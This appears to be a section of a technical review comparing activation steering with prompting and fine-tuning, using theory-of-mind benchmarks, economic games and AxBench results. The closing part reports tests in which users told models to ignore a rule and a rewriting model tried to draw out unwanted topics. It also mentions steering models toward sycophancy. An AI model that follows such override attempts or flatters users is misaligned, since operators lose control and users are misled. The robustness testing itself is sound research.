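The choice of model also matters. On a nested version of the cup story, the base Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. The base model reached 100% when the prompt walked it through the steps, so it can do the task but rarely does without that help, which makes it a good candidate for steering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a riskier choice because it scored 88% on one kind of nested story but only 57% to 65% on another, where it mostly guessed by position.

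A higher score on nested questions might not mean better nested reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) cites evidence that people can answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain, and proposes counting how many separate events a question depends on. If everyone stayed in the room and saw everything, a question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks has the same answer as a question about where the object is.

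### How different the games are

The best evidence that a social vector can carry over to other tasks comes from work on generosity. Zhang and colleagues built vectors from the Dictator Game that also changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour in several other games. One important difference is that the other player's response matters in the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game but not in the Dictator Game.

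In each task, the model reads a short description of a payoff rule and names an amount between zero and a fixed limit. A general preference for naming half the limit would therefore transfer to all the tasks, even if the model had no concern for others.

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B, built from moral dilemmas, is stronger evidence of transfer. But their forgiveness vector had the opposite of the intended effect in some games, as did Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's cooperation direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

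A better test would distinguish choosing generously from choosing a number near half. The table lists four versions of a $100 decision and what each explanation predicts.

| Decision | If the vector increases generosity | If it favours answers near half |
|---|---|---|
| How much of your $100 to give | Rises, possibly above $50 | Moves towards $50 |
| How much of your $100 to keep | Falls, possibly below $50 | Moves towards $50 |
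| How much of the other player's $100 to take | Falls towards $0 | Moves towards $50 |
| Keep $90 and give $10, or keep $60 and give $40, labelled with neutral symbols | The second option more often | No clear change |

The third decision is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite changes for a model that starts out taking a small amount. Even success on all four decisions would show only that a preference had transferred.

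## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector uses very little memory, but making one requires about as many examples as fine-tuning, and the experimenter has to search for settings that work. In direct comparisons, simple averaged vectors, which most of the social experiments used, did far worse than written instructions. Trained vectors have since matched written instructions on some tests, but newer models answer stories like Noor's so well without steering that there is little left to improve.

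### What each method costs

An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a steering vector does too. For a weight matrix with d inputs and e outputs, a LoRA adapter whose two small matrices have width r (the rank) contains

r(d + e)

numbers. Each layer of Llama-3-8B has seven weight matrices. At rank 16, the adapter needs 131,072 numbers for each of two attention matrices, 81,920 for each of the other two, and 294,912 for each of the three feed-forward matrices. The total for one layer is 1,310,720, or 320 times the size of the vector.

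| Llama-3-8B | Numbers | Memory at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| Rank-16 adapter, one layer | 1.3 million | 2.6 MB |
| Instruction of 20 tokens, while in use | 1.3 million | 2.6 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter, all 32 layers | 42 million | 84 MB |
| The model itself | 8 billion | 16 GB |

The ratio of adapter size to vector size depends heavily on the adapter's settings. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the vector. The saving also rarely matters, because even the adapter for all 32 layers is about half a percent of the size of the model. A prompt takes almost no storage, but while the model runs, attention keeps 65,536 numbers in memory for each prompt token. A 20-token instruction therefore takes up about 1.3 million numbers, as much memory as the one-layer adapter.

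Adding a vector takes 4,096 additions per token, which causes almost no delay. A separate rank-16 adapter adds about 0.6% to the arithmetic of the layers it changes. Merging the adapter into the weights removes this extra arithmetic, but Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that merging is impractical when one model serves many adapters, and that swapping adapters during use slows generation. A vector is easier to swap or adjust in strength.

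Steering reduces the need for labelled examples even less. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts, with 72 examples that expressed each concept and 72 that did not. The averaged steering vector needed both sets, while LoRA fine-tuning needed only the first. Data requirements were also similar in the social experiments, where Chulo and Joshi built their belief vectors from 752 story triplets and Li and colleagues trained CoSToM on 1,335 negotiation examples. A prompt needs no labelled examples, although a careful user would want some to test it on.

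Steering also requires a search for good settings. To choose a strength for one concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues had the model answer five instructions at each of 14 strengths, and a judge model scored all 70 replies. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of training settings at each of three layers in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones, which came to 72 or 168 training runs for each method and about 1,000 in all. LoRA got the same search budget, so this kind of search isn't unique to steering. Prompts also take trial and error, but each trial only requires a new sentence.

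The methods differ more in who can use them. Any user can prompt a model, but outside users can steer a closed model only if the company that runs it offers steering as a service.

### Prompting ahead on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for relevance to the request (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

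score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. This lowers the score of a vector that adds the concept but makes the answer worse.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations at several layers) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
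| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Averaged vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Each figure averages the results for two layers. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while the averaged vector did not improve. Probes and averaged vectors detected a concept in a text slightly better than a prompted judge did, yet adding the probe's direction to the activations hardly steered the model, so a direction that detects a concept well may still steer poorly.

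AxBench favours prompting in one respect, because its concepts are easy to name and the models had been trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues note that it checks for side effects only through relevance and fluency, so a method could make the model more sycophantic without losing points.

### Training vectors to catch up

Wu, Yu and colleagues narrowed the gap between steering and prompting by training the vector on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. They trained it so that adding it would make the first reply more likely and removing its direction would make the second more likely. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the trained vector scored 0.892, against 1.075 for prompting. At layer 31 it scored only 0.624, so the choice of layer still mattered a lot. In Gemma-3-27B, it scored 1.269, against 1.547 for prompting and 0.982 for LoRA, though they think a longer search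 might have helped LoRA.

*Steer Like the LLM* closed the gap by copying what a prompt does to the activations. A prompt that asks for sycophancy changes some tokens' activations strongly, such as those where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, and barely changes others. The method imitates this with

h′ = h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Each layer has its own trained vector z, weights w and constant b. The strength λ depends on the activation, and a token stays unchanged when its λ is zero.

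The table compares methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It gives the average trait score out of 100. Each steering method was set to produce text as coherent as the prompted replies.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
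| Trained, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training the vectors and steering every layer. Once every layer was steered, varying the strength added little. A single averaged vector at one layer, as in CAA, performed far worse in all three models.

On AxBench, the all-layer steering method with varying strength scored higher than prompting in both Gemma-2-2B (0.871 to 0.731) and Gemma-2-9B (1.120 to 1.075), although the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant. Prompting did better on some formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these with prompting, 71.9% with the best steering method, and 93.1% with both together.

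These vectors are trained on replies that a prompt produced, so someone first has to find a prompt that works. They could remove the need to process a long instruction with every request, but they are unlikely to teach a model a skill that no prompt can elicit.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench also understated the performance of sparse autoencoders. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. However, the LoRA figure was measured on AxBench's own, more awkward concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler tags, so part of the improvement probably comes from the easier task.

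Poor replies can also get high scores. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that gains on AxBench shrank sharply when replies had to meet a stricter standard of fluency and relevance, and that the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

### Risk and fairness in simulated agents

None of those tests involved a social decision. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, from September 2026, compares prompting with steering in two economic games, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one, a lottery, the model can take 50 units of money or gamble on a 50% chance of a different sum. A player who cares only about the average payoff should start to gamble when that sum passes 100.

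| Intervention | Sum at which the model switches to the gamble |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Persona that is "barely" risk-taking | no change |
| Persona that is "slightly" risk-taking | 20–25 |
| Two autoencoder features, moderate strength | around 75 |
| The same features, higher strength | 65–70 |
| Direction from a probe, range of strengths | about 30 to 200 |
| Instruction to reason first | about 140 |
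| Six worked examples with reasoning | 97–101 |

The probe's direction gave the finest control, with the switching point within about two units of its target on average. The personas had either no effect or an extreme one.

The comparison put prompting at a disadvantage, though. The experimenters kept numerical thresholds out of the personas, so they never tried the obvious instruction, "Take the gamble if it pays at least 75." They adjusted the personas by changing adverbs, but searched for the probe strength that produced each target. The worked examples had little effect even when all six ended in a gamble, perhaps because their reasoning led the model to calculate the average payoff, by which the gamble breaks even at 100.

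In the Ultimatum Game, examples with reasoning did give graded control. As the experimenters raised the share of examples in which the responder accepted, the smallest offer the model would accept varied between about 10 and 40 units. The probe covered a similarly wide range, from 30 to 60. Steering's advantage therefore appeared mainly in the lottery. The tests of the stronger prompts also used different software and a higher sampling temperature than the main experiments, so small differences are hard to interpret.

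It is also unclear what the probes measured. The experimenters trained them on the model's own choices in each game, labelling a gamble as risk-taking and an accepted offer as altruism. The direction each probe learned may represent little more than the answer the model is about to give. The altruism label is also questionable because a purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero.

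On two creativity tasks, the best prompts did better than steering with autoencoder features. Asking the model to reason before listing uses for a brick raised its score by 1.52 points on a 10-point scale, while steering lowered it by 0.23.

### How much is left to fix

The belief experiments steered models such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, which often failed the basic test. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several classic tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can reason at length before answering. Only Grok 3 mini lost points on the Sally-Anne task and its nested version. Claude got full marks even with its reasoning switched off.

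Other tests used newly written stories with small changes that alter the right answer, and nearly every model failed two kinds. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu should see the flower after coming home, but the models answered that Adu would look for it on the chest. In the other kind, the container is transparent, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit.

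De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the scene. A simpler explanation is that the models matched the stories to a familiar test and gave its usual answer. Claude's reasoning included a description of the flower story as a "classic false belief task". If the simpler explanation is right, a vector that favours the outdated belief would make this failure worse.

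De Haan and colleagues also collected published benchmark scores, given as percentages. ParaphrasedToMi is a reworded set of stories about moved objects. On FANToM, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly.

| Model | BigToM | ParaphrasedToMi, true belief | ParaphrasedToMi, false belief | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
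| o1-preview | 98.3 | 36.0 | 100.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.8 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 96.4 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.6 | 90.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are already old, yet they nearly solved BigToM. Steering raised Llama-2-13B-chat's score on Forward Belief to 91%, counting a story as correct only if the model got both versions right. Although that measure is stricter than the one in the table, switching to a newer model is a better way to improve answers to BigToM's questions than steering an old one.

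The other two benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On ParaphrasedToMi, o1-preview strongly favours the false-belief answer and QwQ-32B-Preview the true-belief one. A fixed steering vector might correct a one-sided preference like QwQ's, and researchers could test this because the model's weights are open. FANToM looks harder to improve this way because the model has to track what several people missed.

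Any steering experiment should include a good prompt as a baseline. De Haan and colleagues, for example, describe prompting the model to pick out what a character knows before answering. A step-by-step prompt was enough for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to solve the nested cup story.

### Where steering still has a use

The most practical use of steering is graded control. Someone simulating a market might want a thousand buyers with slightly different attitudes to risk, and it is easier to vary the steering strength than to write a thousand personas. The strength still needs calibrating against behaviour in each game.

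Steering is also useful for studying what causes a model's answers. A prompt changes many activations at once, so researchers can't tell from a changed answer which ones mattered. Adding one direction at one layer tests the effect of that direction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage, which makes it less suitable for products but still a good way to check what a feature does.

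A steering vector can also be harder for users to override than a prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues told Gemma-3 models to avoid certain behaviours, then had users tell the models to ignore that rule. The score again runs from 0 to 2 and combines keeping to the rule with relevance and fluency. With the rule written before the user's message, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.427 and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.275. With a trained vector in place of the written rule, they scored 0.870 and 0.734. The written rule was easier to override in the larger model, probably because that model was also better at following the user's instructions.

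In a separate test, Wu, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite users' requests to draw out an unwanted topic. A written rule worked better than the vector in this test, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 in the larger model. The rules that users told the model to ignore were simple and covered the content and form of a reply, so it is still untested whether a vector could stop a negotiating agent from giving in to a partner who tells it to forget its instructions.
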